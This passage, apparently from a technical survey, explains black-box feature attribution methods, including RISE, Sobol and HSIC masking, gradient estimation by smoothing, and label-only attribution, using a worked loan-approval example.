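RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) covers about half of the image at once, in random combinations:

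1. Draw a 7×7 grid of zeros and ones, each with probability 1/2.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256×256 pixels, blending neighbouring cells to give the mask soft edges, and crop a 224×224 area at a random position.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which dims the removed areas to zero, and query the classifier for the score of one class.
4. Repeat with new masks, then average the masks, weighting each by its score.

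The soft edges avoid adding sharp outlines that the classifier might respond to, and the random crop moves the patch boundaries around. For $N$ masks $M_1,\ldots,M_N$ and an image $I$, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda)=\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. Apart from the soft edges, as Covert and colleagues note, this estimates the average score over the masks that keep the pixel.

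For the loan applicant, the average output is 3/4 over the masks that keep default history, 1/2 over those that keep income, and 1/2 over those that keep debt. A feature the classifier ignored would get 3/8, the average over all masks, so a high value does not by itself mean a feature matters. Subtracting 3/8 leaves 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, which are half the coefficients of the equally weighted LIME fit. This relationship holds for any classifier if every piece has an even chance of being kept, so with enough queries the two methods rank the pieces in the same order.

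Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 queries per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two standard image networks. Some maps still had background noise, especially when objects varied in size. Part of the noise comes from the formula, which divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel instead of the actual number. Even if every mask gave a score of 0.9, so that no pixel mattered, the pixel values would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.014 for 4,000 on-off masks.

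The maps can still explain a mistake. ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. The deletion score is the average class probability as pixels are removed in order of importance, so lower is better. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 and the sliding square scored 0.142, but RISE used about 18 times as many queries.

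### Measuring interactions between patches

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, measure how much of the variation in the score comes from each patch. They use Sobol indices, which engineers and physicists use to trace variation in a model's output to its inputs. If $M_i$ is the mask value of patch $i$ and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the other mask values, the first-order and total indices are

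$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[f\mid M_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},\qquad S_{T_i}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The first-order index is the share of the variance that the patch explains by itself. The total index also includes every interaction that involves the patch. The loan classifier has these values under random on-off masks:

| Feature | Average output when kept | First-order index | Total index |
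|---|---|---|---|
| No recent default | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Steady income | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Low debt | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.73, the same as the $R^2$ of the equally weighted linear fit. The total index of steady income is four times its first-order index, so most of its influence depends on the other features.

To estimate the indices, Fel and colleagues draw two sets of $N$ masks. For each patch, they copy the first set and replace only that patch's values with those from the second set. Any difference in output between a mask and its copy is due to that patch, and half the average squared difference estimates the numerator of the total index. With $d$ patches, this takes $N(d+2)$ queries. They use an 11×11 grid and $N=32$, for 3,936 queries. Their mask values range between 0 and 1, so patches can be partly dimmed. They choose the masks from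 a sequence that covers the possible combinations more evenly than random draws.

Sobol maps become stable sooner than RISE maps. Fel and colleagues tested both methods on 500 images with a 7×7 grid, comparing each method's map after 1,000 queries with its own map after 10,000. The rank correlation was 0.8 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE. Because each method was compared only with itself, the test measures stability and not accuracy.

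Variance has no sign, so a Sobol index does not show whether a patch raises or lowers the score. Fel and colleagues offer a variant that takes the sign from leave-one-out, but this is risky for a classifier with flat regions. For example, removing only steady income leaves the loan decision unchanged, so the sign is zero and the variant misses an influence that the total index detected.

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, reduce the number of queries with a different measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It compares the whole distribution of scores when a patch is kept with the distribution when it is removed. For on-off masks with even odds, their definition simplifies to

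$$\mathrm{HSIC}_i=\frac{1}{8}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y_1,Y_1')]+\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y_0,Y_0')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y_1,Y_0)]\Bigr)$$

Here $Y_1$ and $Y_1'$ are scores from two independent masks that keep the patch, and $Y_0$ and $Y_0'$ are scores from two that remove it. The function $\ell$ measures similarity, and falls from 1 towards 0 as two scores move apart. HSIC is zero if the patch makes no difference to the distribution of scores. It can detect a patch that changes the spread of the scores but not their average. A hard label contains no such extra information. For the loan classifier, HSIC is nine times as large for default history as for income, the same ratio as for the first-order Sobol indices.

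HSIC uses every query to estimate the importance of every patch, whereas most queries in the Sobol method help estimate only one. Novello and colleagues used 764 or 1,536 queries on a 7×7 grid. With 764 queries on ResNet50, HSIC took about one second per image, compared with 5.3 seconds for Sobol and 8.4 for RISE. HSIC had the best deletion scores of the query-only methods, but RISE did better on insertion, which reveals pixels in order of importance instead of removing them. Novello and colleagues attribute this to sharp maps doing well on deletion and diffuse maps doing well on insertion.

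The same queries can also be used to estimate interactions between pairs of patches. Novello and colleagues compute HSIC for two patches jointly and subtract the HSIC of each patch alone, using a similarity function that makes this subtraction valid. For a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers was 9.2, while the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. They chose such pictures as illustrations, and many images have no notable interactions. A 7×7 grid has 1,176 pairs, so the largest estimate may also be partly due to chance.

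The approach extends to object detectors if their output can be reduced to a score. Novello and colleagues used a score that combines the overlap between the original box and the box predicted after masking with the similarity of their class probabilities. When a detector labelled a zebra as a cat, the attribution map highlighted a real cat in the corner of the picture.

### Searching for the regions that matter

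Hierarchical masking starts with a few large regions and subdivides only those whose removal affects the score. If one square in a 16×16 grid determines the output, finding it by covering each square in turn takes 256 queries. Dividing the image into quarters and repeatedly subdividing the quarter that matters takes 16. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) uses this approach without random masks, so repeated runs on a deterministic classifier give the same map. The method fills each removed region with its average colour, which performed about 1% better than a zero or blurred replacement at locating objects.

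The search can miss evidence that appears in two places. If two eyes are in different quarters of the image and either is enough for the classification, covering one quarter at a time has no effect, so the search discards both quarters. Starting with larger regions does not fully solve this. In the loan example, the search would split income and debt because removing both changes the decision, but removing either one alone changes nothing.

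Greedy search works in the opposite direction, starting with an empty image and repeatedly adding the region that raises the score most. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, report that ranking 64 superpixels this way takes about 4,080 queries. The first choices can be poor because some regions are useful only in combination. Gu and colleagues tested two ways to find a better starting set. CoPAIR merges the superpixels into coarse groups and tries the groups singly and in pairs. TRACE samples masks that keep a fixed number of superpixels, selects the highest-scoring masks, and then samples the regions they keep more often.

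| Search method | Insertion score, CLIP RN101 | Insertion score, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy only | 0.668 | 0.841 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.704 | 0.839 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 0.848 |

Coarse groups helped most on one network but slightly hurt results on the other, so the best grouping depends on the classifier. Both methods used fewer queries in total than greedy search alone.

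Gu and colleagues also applied their methods to models that answer questions about pictures, using the probability of an answer token as the score. They tested 270 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B about whether an object was present. Showing the model only the regions chosen by TRACE corrected 255 of them, and showing it only CoPAIR's coarser regions corrected 228. A small part of the picture is therefore often enough for a correct answer, but this does not establish that the regions explain the original mistake, because the search selected them for their effect on the score.

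### A black-box method that needs gradients

The term "model-agnostic" does not always mean that a method needs only queries. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, use the term for a method that looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the classifier lose confidence. With mask value 1 for a pixel that is kept and 0 for one that is removed, it minimizes

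$$\lambda\sum_u \bigl(1-m(u)\bigr)+f_c\bigl(\Phi(x;m)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi(x;m)$ is the masked image and $f_c$ is the score of class $c$. The first term penalizes large removals, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Fong and Vedaldi minimize this objective by gradient descent, although it does not require a gradient. Their method works with any network architecture because it does not use particular layers, but its standard form needs a differentiable model. A random forest would give a zero gradient almost everywhere, so the classifier would no longer affect the mask. The gradients of a smooth network behind an interface could be estimated from queries, but this would take many of them. Their mask for GoogLeNet has 28×28 cells and takes 300 steps to optimize, so changing one cell at a time would take 785 queries per step, or more than 235,000 in total.

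Optimizing a mask can also introduce artifacts, which random masks mostly avoid. In one photograph, the optimization added sharp, unnatural patterns to the sky instead of removing the pole, and this lowered the score just as well. Fong and Vedaldi reduce such artifacts by using a coarse, smooth mask, moving it slightly at random during the optimization, and blurring the removed areas instead of replacing them with a constant colour.

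### Removing words from a text

The simplest way to remove a word is to delete it. Leave-one-out does this for each word in turn, using one query per word. But deletion can also break the sentence's grammar. Deleting "not" from "The plot was not believable" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "believable" leaves a fragment. The score may change a lot in both cases, but the second change may partly reflect the broken grammar.

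Removing many words at once makes this worse. Fel and colleagues adapted their Sobol method to film reviews by deleting a random half of the words in each copy. To test the resulting rankings, they removed up to 20 words in order of attribution and tracked the classifier's score. On this test, where lower is better, the Sobol rankings got 0.66 for a classifier built on the language model BERT, or 0.60 for the signed version, while leave-one-out got 0.53. The Sobol result improved to 0.53 when the random copies lost only about one word in twenty. For these reviews, capturing interactions was less useful than keeping the text close to the original.

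Replacing a word with a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word, keeps the other words in their positions. This works best for models trained with such a token. BERT was pretrained with one, but if it was later fine-tuned as a classifier on complete reviews, the fine-tuning data may not have included the token. A model without a mask token processes a placeholder as ordinary text, which may have its own meaning.

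A language model can instead fill the gap with a plausible word, which is conditional removal for text. The result is usually grammatical, but its meaning depends on the word inserted. "The plot was ___ believable" could become "very believable" or "barely believable", so an explanation should average over several replacements, each of which requires a query. The surrounding words may also lead the model to insert a word similar to the one removed. In "a dull, tedious and ___ film", most replacements will be negative, so the explanation assigns the removed word little importance even if the classifier relies on it.

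The choice of score also affects the attribution. For text classifiers, Interpreto uses logits by default, the class scores before the model converts them into probabilities. A probability also depends on the scores of the other classes, so a word can raise the probability of "joy" merely by lowering the score for "sadness". Poché and colleagues estimate that an attribution without gradients typically takes 10 to 100 forward passes.

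### Language models that return only text

Many language models are available only through an interface that returns text, and the same prompt can produce a different reply each time. If the reply differs after a word in the prompt is changed, that change may therefore not be the cause.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare samples of replies instead. They collect 40 replies to the original prompt, replace one token with a synonym from GPT-4, and collect 40 more. An embedding model turns every reply into a list of numbers, such that replies with similar meanings are close together. The score for the replacement is the energy distance between the two samples:

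$$E=2\,\overline{d}(Y,Y')-\overline{d}(Y,Y)-\overline{d}(Y',Y')$$

Here $\overline{d}(Y,Y')$ is the average distance between original and new replies, and the other two terms are the average distances within each sample. A permutation test shuffles the 80 replies 500 times to estimate how often chance alone produces a distance as large. Rauba and colleagues then average the scores and the p-values over several synonyms.

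Explaining even a short prompt this way can take thousands of replies. With 50 different tokens and three synonyms for each, the method needs 6,040, assuming that it reuses the 40 replies to the original prompt. Synonym replacement is also a narrower test than removal. Replacing "chest" with a good synonym tests only whether the wording matters, so a crucial symptom can get a low score if the model responds to both words in the same way.

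The evidence for the method is limited because there are no correct attributions to compare its results with. In a clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, which Rauba and colleagues take as confirmation that the model is stable. But 40 replies may be too few to detect a small effect, and averaging p-values does not preserve their usual error rate. The rankings from seven models agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Rauba and colleagues attribute this to real differences between the models, but sampling noise could also lower the correlations.

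In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) attribute one sentence of a reply to the sentences of the prompt. They adapt LIME to this task by removing random prompt sentences, asking the model for a new reply, and scoring how much worse the reply gets. The prompts in their benchmarks average about 15 sentences, and they allow at most 1,000 queries per prompt.

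Their own method, ESCI, queries the target model only during training. They collect 20,000 replies from it and train a second model to distinguish the target's real prompt-reply pairs from mismatched ones. A smaller network then learns to select the prompt sentences that fit a given sentence of the reply. Explanations need no further queries, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total than LIME after 20 prompts. But if the provider replaces the target model, ESCI may need to be retrained.

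To test the selected sentences, Rezaee and colleagues asked the target model to write biographies from lists of facts. They queried it once with only the selected facts and once with only the others. A separate classifier scored, from 0 to 1, how strongly each new reply implied the original sentence. The table shows the first score minus the second, so higher is better.

| How the facts were selected | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
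|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| The target model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.283 |

ESCI came close to LIME on this measure. When Rezaee and colleagues compared the similarity of sentence embeddings, LIME's advantage on Llama was much larger, at 0.301 against 0.023. They attribute this to LIME's tendency to pick facts that share words with the reply. They also say that ESCI beats the target models' own explanations, but on the measure in the table this is true only for Llama.

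The score compares only whether a reply implies or contradicts a fact, and ignores the neutral option, which applies when the reply omits the fact. This may partly explain why Llama's replies still scored 0.51 after the facts that ESCI selected were removed, although the model may also have known some of them already. ESCI also learns mainly from observed prompts and replies, so it can identify a sentence that usually goes with a certain kind of reply, but only a new query can test whether removing that sentence changes the output.

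## Can a gradient be estimated where none exists?

When a feature is numerical, such as income or pixel brightness, queries can shift its value by small amounts to estimate how steeply the classifier's output changes. If the classifier is a smooth model behind an interface, this estimate can approximate its gradient. A decision forest or a rule-based classifier has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a nonzero estimate describes a different function, created by the shifts.

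### Recovering a hidden slope

The simplest estimate is a central finite difference, which moves one feature up and down by a step $h$:

$$\frac{f(x+h)-f(x-h)}{2h}$$

The estimate takes two queries per feature. For a smooth model, it approaches the true slope as $h$ shrinks, as long as the interface returns enough digits. If the true slope is 0.01 and $h$ is 0.1, the two scores differ by only 0.002, which rounding to two decimals usually hides. Rounding turns the smooth model into a step function, so the outsider needs a larger $h$.

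Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least 50,000 a year, and an applicant earns 52,000. With income measured in thousands and a step of 1, the queries at 51 and 53 both return an approval, so the estimated gradient is 0. With a step of 3, the query at 49 returns a rejection and the query at 55 an approval, so the estimate is 1/6, or about 0.167. Every step up to 2 gives 0, and every larger step $h$ gives $1/(2h)$. Shrinking the step leads to the correct gradient of 0, but the applicant learns nothing from it.

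### Smoothing the threshold with noise

Smoothing replaces the single step with many random ones. If $u$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ is the noise scale, the smoothed function is

$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x+\sigma u)\right]$$

For the lender, this is the probability that the applicant is approved after a random change in income. It rises gradually from 0 to 1 as income increases, so it has a slope everywhere even though the lender's rule does not.

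Queries alone are enough to estimate that slope. A noisy copy $z=x+\sigma u$ follows a bell curve $p(z)$ centred on $x$, so the smoothed function is $\int f(z)\,p(z)\,dz$. Moving $x$ moves the bell curve and leaves $f(z)$ unchanged. The derivative therefore acts only on $p$, where it produces the factor $(z-x)/\sigma^2$, or $u/\sigma$:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x+\sigma u)\,u\right]$$

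The estimator never differentiates $f$, so $f$ can have jumps. The outputs of $f$ only need to have an average, as scores and labels always do. For this reason, *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) describes the general version, the score-function estimator, as suitable for discrete functions and black-box simulators.

For the lender, the smoothed slope is exactly $\varphi(2/\sigma)/\sigma$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and 2 is the applicant's distance from the threshold.

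| Noise scale σ | Smoothed output at 52 | Smoothed slope at 52 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.977 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.841 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.039 |

The slope is steepest when $\sigma$ equals the distance to the threshold. With less noise, fewer copies fall below the threshold. With more noise, more copies do, but the change from rejection to approval is spread over a wider range of incomes.

With one feature, the smoothed slope is a weighted average of central finite differences over random step sizes, with larger steps weighted more heavily. At $\sigma=1$, most steps are shorter than 2 and contribute 0, like the step of 1 above.

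Averaging the rule's own gradients over the noisy copies would not work. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows this with a step function. Every copy has a gradient of 0, so their average is 0, but the gradient of the average output is positive. The two differ because the output changes only at the jump, which random copies practically never hit exactly.

### The noise scale is part of the question

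None of the three slopes in the table is more correct than the others, because the rule's real slope is 0. At $\sigma=1$ the estimate describes how approval responds when incomes vary by about a thousand, and at $\sigma=10$ when they vary by about ten thousand. Sarpong and Commey list the choice of neighbourhood among the assumptions a study should report with its attributions, which here means reporting $\sigma$.

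The noise scale also changes how features compare with each other. Suppose the lender also requires savings of at least 10,000 and the applicant has 16,000. At $\sigma=2$, income accounts for 98% of the total slope because it is much closer to its threshold. At $\sigma=10$, its share is 60%. Both figures assume the same noise for income and savings. To compare features in different units, such as income and age, the user first has to decide how many years correspond to a thousand in income.

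Smoothing has an advantage over LIME's bins, which give every applicant in a bin the same coefficient. With the income rule and $\sigma=2$, the slope is 0.199 for someone at the threshold, 0.121 for someone earning 52,000 and almost 0 for someone earning 58,000. The slope therefore indicates how close an applicant is to rejection, if the noise scale is known.

### Why more features mean more noise

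The estimator is right on average, but a single run can be far off. At $\sigma=1$, estimating the slope of 0.054 with a 10% standard error takes about 30,000 queries. Most of the noise arises because nearly every copy returns 1, so the estimator averages large positive and negative values of $u$ that cancel only over many queries. Subtracting the applicant's own output and averaging $(f(x+\sigma u)-f(x))\,u/\sigma$ leaves the expected value unchanged and reduces the number of queries to about 4,400. With the same subtraction at $\sigma=2$, it takes fewer than 600.

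Pairing each $u$ with $-u$ is the other common correction. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* compares these versions on a smooth cubic function and finds that both corrections reduce the error and keep the estimate stable as $\sigma$ shrinks. For the lender's threshold, pairing is only about as efficient per query as subtracting the applicant's output.

Each additional feature adds error to the estimate, even if the classifier ignores it. Suppose the lender's program also receives 10,000 irrelevant numbers. After 1,000 queries at $\sigma=2$, each irrelevant number gets a random attribution of around 0.006. That is small next to income's 0.121, but the irrelevant entries together form a vector about five times as long as the true gradient. Income would still rank first because it has all the signal. In a photograph, the signal is spread over thousands of pixels, and each pixel's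 share may be smaller than the noise.

For a linear function with $d$ features, a gradient estimate from one random query has a total variance of $d+1$ times the gradient's squared length. Finite differences recover the gradient exactly from $d+1$ queries, whereas an estimate from the same number of random queries has a cosine similarity of only about 0.7 to the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction. Random noise is therefore useful when the function has steps or when $d+1$ queries are too many, but otherwise finite differences use queries more efficiently.

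Robotics researchers face a similar trade-off, because a simulated robot's motion changes abruptly when it touches the ground. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) shows that averaging the simulator's own gradients gives a biased estimate in such cases, while the query-only estimator is unbiased but often has high variance. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that switches between the two estimators near discontinuities, and concludes that careful control of the variance often matters more in practice.

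### GEEX and its path version

*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024) applies the estimator to images. It first uses the estimated gradient itself as the attribution, called GE. Like a real gradient, GE approaches 0 once a score levels off near 1, even if the score depends entirely on the feature in question. For the same reason, the lender's rule would give an applicant on 80,000 a slope of almost 0.

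Their main method, GEEX, avoids this by estimating gradients along a straight line from a baseline $r$ to the input. Integrated gradients, an established method for neural networks, does the same with exact gradients. Each GEEX query picks a random position $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 on the line and adds fresh noise:

$$\text{attribution}=(x-r)\odot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(r+\alpha_i(x-r)+\sigma u_i\bigr)\,\frac{u_i}{\sigma}$$

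Cai and Wunder prove that the attributions add up to $f(x)-f(r)$ as the number of queries grows, but for a step function the sum converges to the difference between the smoothed outputs. With a baseline of 0, the income attribution for the applicant earning 52,000 is 0.98 at $\sigma=1$, 0.84 at $\sigma=2$ and 0.58 at $\sigma=10$, although the real difference in output is 1. The attribution is still much steadier than the slope, because the line from the baseline to the applicant crosses the threshold wherever the threshold lies between them.

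When there are several features, a straight-line path can also give almost no credit to one that matters. In the example with savings, income and savings both start at 0, and approval requires both to reach their thresholds. Along the line to the applicant's values, savings reach their threshold well before income does, so the decision changes when income crosses 50,000. At $\sigma=2$, savings get an attribution of less than 0.01 and income gets nearly all the rest. Shapley values with the same baseline would give each 1/2.

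Cai and Wunder used 5,000 queries per image and paired each noise pattern with its negative. They tested a small convolutional network on greyscale images of digits and clothes, and Inception V3 on photographs. The table gives the average share of the network's confidence lost as pixels are replaced in order of attribution, so higher is better.

| Method | Access | Digits, baseline values | Photographs, baseline values | Photographs, random values |
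|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.943 | 0.881 | 0.916 |
| GEEX | Queries | 0.947 | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| RISE | Queries | 0.910 | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.865 | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| GE | Queries | 0.883 | 0.381 | 0.729 |
| Random order | None | 0.309 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

GEEX scored best among the query-only methods in each column. On photographs it fell behind integrated gradients, which is unsurprising with 5,000 queries for more than 268,000 colour values. The gap narrowed as Cai and Wunder added queries. To reduce noise in the photograph results, they also blurred the noise patterns so that neighbouring pixels changed together. They acknowledge that this violates the estimator's assumption of independent noise.

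GE did worse than a random order on photographs. Estimation error is not the only cause, since averaged exact gradients scored just 0.378 when pixels were replaced with baseline values. Replacing a pixel that already resembles the baseline changes almost nothing, and only methods that multiply by $x-r$ give such pixels low attributions. The test with baseline values therefore probably favours GEEX and integrated gradients. The averaged exact gradients scored 0.856 when the replacement values were random.

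Cai and Wunder mention tree-based models as a reason to want a query-only method, but every model in their experiments is a neural network with a gradient. The results show that GEEX can approximate a gradient method when the gradient is hidden, but they are not evidence about forests or rule-based models.

### Likelihood-ratio saliency maps

*Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same estimator under the name "likelihood-ratio method". The method adds Gaussian noise to an image, multiplies each score by the noise that produced it, and averages the results. The estimated gradient can replace the exact one in any gradient-based method, including integrated gradients.

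They also compared the estimate with the gradient from backpropagation. The cosine similarity was 7.8% with 1,000 noisy copies, 11.4% with 10,000 and 20.5% with 100,000. Even a perfectly linear network would reach only about 25% with 10,000 copies of a 224 × 224 colour image, according to the variance formula above.

Zhang and colleagues raised the similarity to 38.5% by adding noise to one random rectangular block at a time, with each block a tenth of the image's size. Their proof that blocks reduce the variance assumes that each pixel receives noise equally often with and without blocks. If a block covers a tenth of the pixels, meeting this assumption takes ten times as many queries.

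Despite these low similarities, the maps scored well on 1,000 photographs. On ResNet-18, integrated gradients had a deletion score (lower is better) of 10.3% with estimated gradients and 11.9% with exact gradients, while RISE scored 13.3%. Zhang and colleagues credit the smoothing effect of the noise. But if a poor approximation of the gradient can score better than the exact gradient, a good deletion score is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

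The networks in this comparison were again differentiable. Two smaller tests came closer to a classifier without a gradient. In one, Zhang and colleagues used labels from Google's image-recognition service. They turned each label into a number by measuring its distance from the correct label in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. With at most 10,000 queries per image, the estimated gradients helped them fool the service on 41 of 50 images at the largest permitted change, against 32 for the best competing attack. This shows that the estimates point towards a change of label, but not that each pixel's attribution is right. The other was a demonstration on GPT-Vision, with a few example maps and no correct answers to compare them with.

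### When LIME and SmoothGrad agree

SmoothGrad, a method for neural networks, averages the exact gradients at many noisy copies of an input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, by Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, compares it with C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME fits an ordinary linear regression to the outputs at Gaussian copies of the input, without bins, kernel weights or a limit on the number of features. If both methods use the same noise, their expected explanations are identical:

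$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(z,f(z)\bigr)$$

For C-LIME, this is the standard formula for a regression slope with independent features. It also equals $\mathbb{E}[f(x+\sigma u)\,u]/\sigma$, so C-LIME estimates the smoothed gradient from queries alone. For SmoothGrad, the proof uses Stein's lemma, which converts an average gradient into a covariance.

Agarwal and colleagues state the result for any function, but it fails for a threshold. At $\sigma=2$, C-LIME gives the applicant on 52,000 an expected coefficient of 0.121, while SmoothGrad gives 0. Their proof uses a version of Stein's lemma that requires only that the gradient exist almost everywhere, as it does for a step function. *A comment on Stein's unbiased risk estimate for reduced rank estimators* (2017) points out that the lemma generally needs a stronger condition, which rules out jumps. Zhang and colleagues' claim that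 their estimator has the same expected value as the average gradient fails for the same reason. The query-only method is therefore the informative one for forests and rule lists, where access to exact gradients adds nothing.

Agarwal and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this problem because they used small, smooth networks with at most 15 inputs. The two explanations were close after about 100 copies, and SmoothGrad stabilised faster. Their theoretical guarantees also favour SmoothGrad, because the number of copies needed for a fixed accuracy grows with $\ln d$ for SmoothGrad and with $d\ln d$ for C-LIME.

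SmoothGrad can lose this advantage on a function that is continuous but very steep. Suppose the lender's output rises in a straight line from 0 at 49.99 to 1 at 50.01. The two methods have the same expected value, but at $\sigma=2$ only about one copy in 400 lands on the ramp, where the gradient is nonzero. An average of 100 exact gradients is therefore 0 in nearly four runs out of five. The query-only estimator performs almost the same as it did for the threshold.

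### Smoothing over masks

Gaussian noise requires features that can take intermediate values, but the small loan classifier accepts only zeros and ones. *GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025) extends the approach to any type of input by estimating gradients in a proxy space instead of the input space. The resulting path method provably gives unbiased estimates of Shapley values.

For the loan classifier, averaging gradients along a path gives the exact Shapley values. If a random mask keeps each feature independently with its own probability, the average output is a smooth function of the three probabilities. Its slope for a feature is the average output with that feature kept minus the average output with it removed. When all three probabilities equal $t$, the slope for default history is the probability that at least one of the other two features remains, $2t-t^2$. The slope for steady income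 is the probability that default history remains and low debt does not, $t(1-t)$. Averaging these slopes as $t$ goes from 0 to 1 gives Shapley values of 2/3 for default history and 1/6 for steady income, and low debt also gets 1/6 by symmetry. This calculation does not use a noise scale.

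## What can be explained when the classifier returns only a label?

Averaging over noise or masks works with either hard labels or scores, but each label carries much less information. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 0.5 and returns only the decision. If removing an applicant's low debt lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.51, leave-one-out on the score gives debt an attribution of 0.48. On the label it gives 0, because the lender approves both versions. Most small perturbations leave the label unchanged, so the user learns little from most queries.

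### Getting a graded quantity from labels

Marginal removal recovers some of the lost detail if it draws replacements from many background rows. Suppose two approved applicants score 0.51 and 0.99. If we replace each applicant's debt with that of 100 other people, one at a time, the lender might reject the first applicant 60 times and the second only twice. Removing debt then lowers the approval rate by 0.60 for the first applicant and 0.02 for the second.

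These rates measure how often the label stays the same, not how confident the classifier is. The Shapley values of both applicants add up to the same total, 1 minus the approval rate in the background data, because both have the label 1 when every feature is kept. The difference in confidence affects only how this total is divided among the features.

An approval rate $p$ estimated from $n$ random rows has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a rate of one half, the standard error is 0.05 with 100 rows and 0.01 with 2,500. Scores usually vary less than labels. If their standard deviation across the rows were 0.2, 100 rows would give a standard error of 0.02, and labels would need about six times as many queries for the same precision. A fitted surrogate may lose less precision when it has only labels, since Burger's results were almost the same with labels as with probabilities.

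An attribution is a difference between two rates, so its standard error is larger still, about 0.07 if each rate comes from its own 100 rows. Using the same rows for both coalitions reduces this error. If removing a feature flips 10 of 100 decisions, all in the same direction, the standard error of the difference is only 0.03.

### When identical queries return different labels

A language model that samples its words may label the same film review "positive" on one query and "negative" on the next. Suppose it labels the original review positive 90% of the time, and 70% of the time after a certain word is removed. Querying each version once gives different labels 34% of the time. But querying the original twice also gives different labels 18% of the time, so a single changed label is weak evidence that the word matters.

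The word's effect is the difference between the two rates, and estimating it takes repeated queries of both versions. If 100 queries of each give rates of 0.90 and 0.70, the difference is 0.20 with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.31. For a single rate, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use a standard bound that holds whatever the true rate is. To be within $\varepsilon$ of it with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to make

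$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent queries. With 95% confidence, that is 185 queries for an error of at most 0.1, and 738 for 0.05.

An explanation of a whole review should use more queries on the original than on each changed version, because the original is part of every comparison. If it tests 25 words, the original should get about five times (the square root of 25) as many queries as each changed version. A budget of 3,000 queries then allows 500 for the original and 100 for each word. For rates near one half, the standard error of each difference is 0.055, compared with 0.066 for an even split. Testing 25 irrelevant words at the usual 5% level would still flag about one of them by chance.

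Repeating queries is wasteful when the aim is an average over background rows. With $m$ rows and $r$ queries of each, the variance of the estimated rate is

$$\frac{V_{\text{rows}}}{m}+\frac{V_{\text{noise}}}{mr}$$

where $V_{\text{rows}}$ is the variation in the approval rate from row to row and $V_{\text{noise}}$ is the average variation between identical queries. For a fixed total of $mr$ queries, the second term is constant and the first is smallest when $r$ is 1, so every query should use a new row. Querying some rows twice is useful only for measuring the noise. Half the share of pairs that disagree is an estimate of $V_{\text{noise}}$.

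### Searching for the boundary

Binary search can use labels alone to find the value of a numerical feature at which the decision changes. The lender who approves incomes of at least 50,000 rejects an income of 0 and approves one of 100,000, so the search starts with that range. Each query tests the midpoint of the remaining range, and the half whose ends have the same label is discarded. After 14 queries, the range has shrunk to about 6, which locates the threshold to within 10. Checking every multiple of 10 would take about 10,000 queries.

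From this result, an applicant earning 52,000 learns that the lender would still approve them if their income were 2,000 lower and nothing else changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) similarly conclude in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that repeatedly evaluating the model can work better than complex attribution methods once the user has defined the question precisely.

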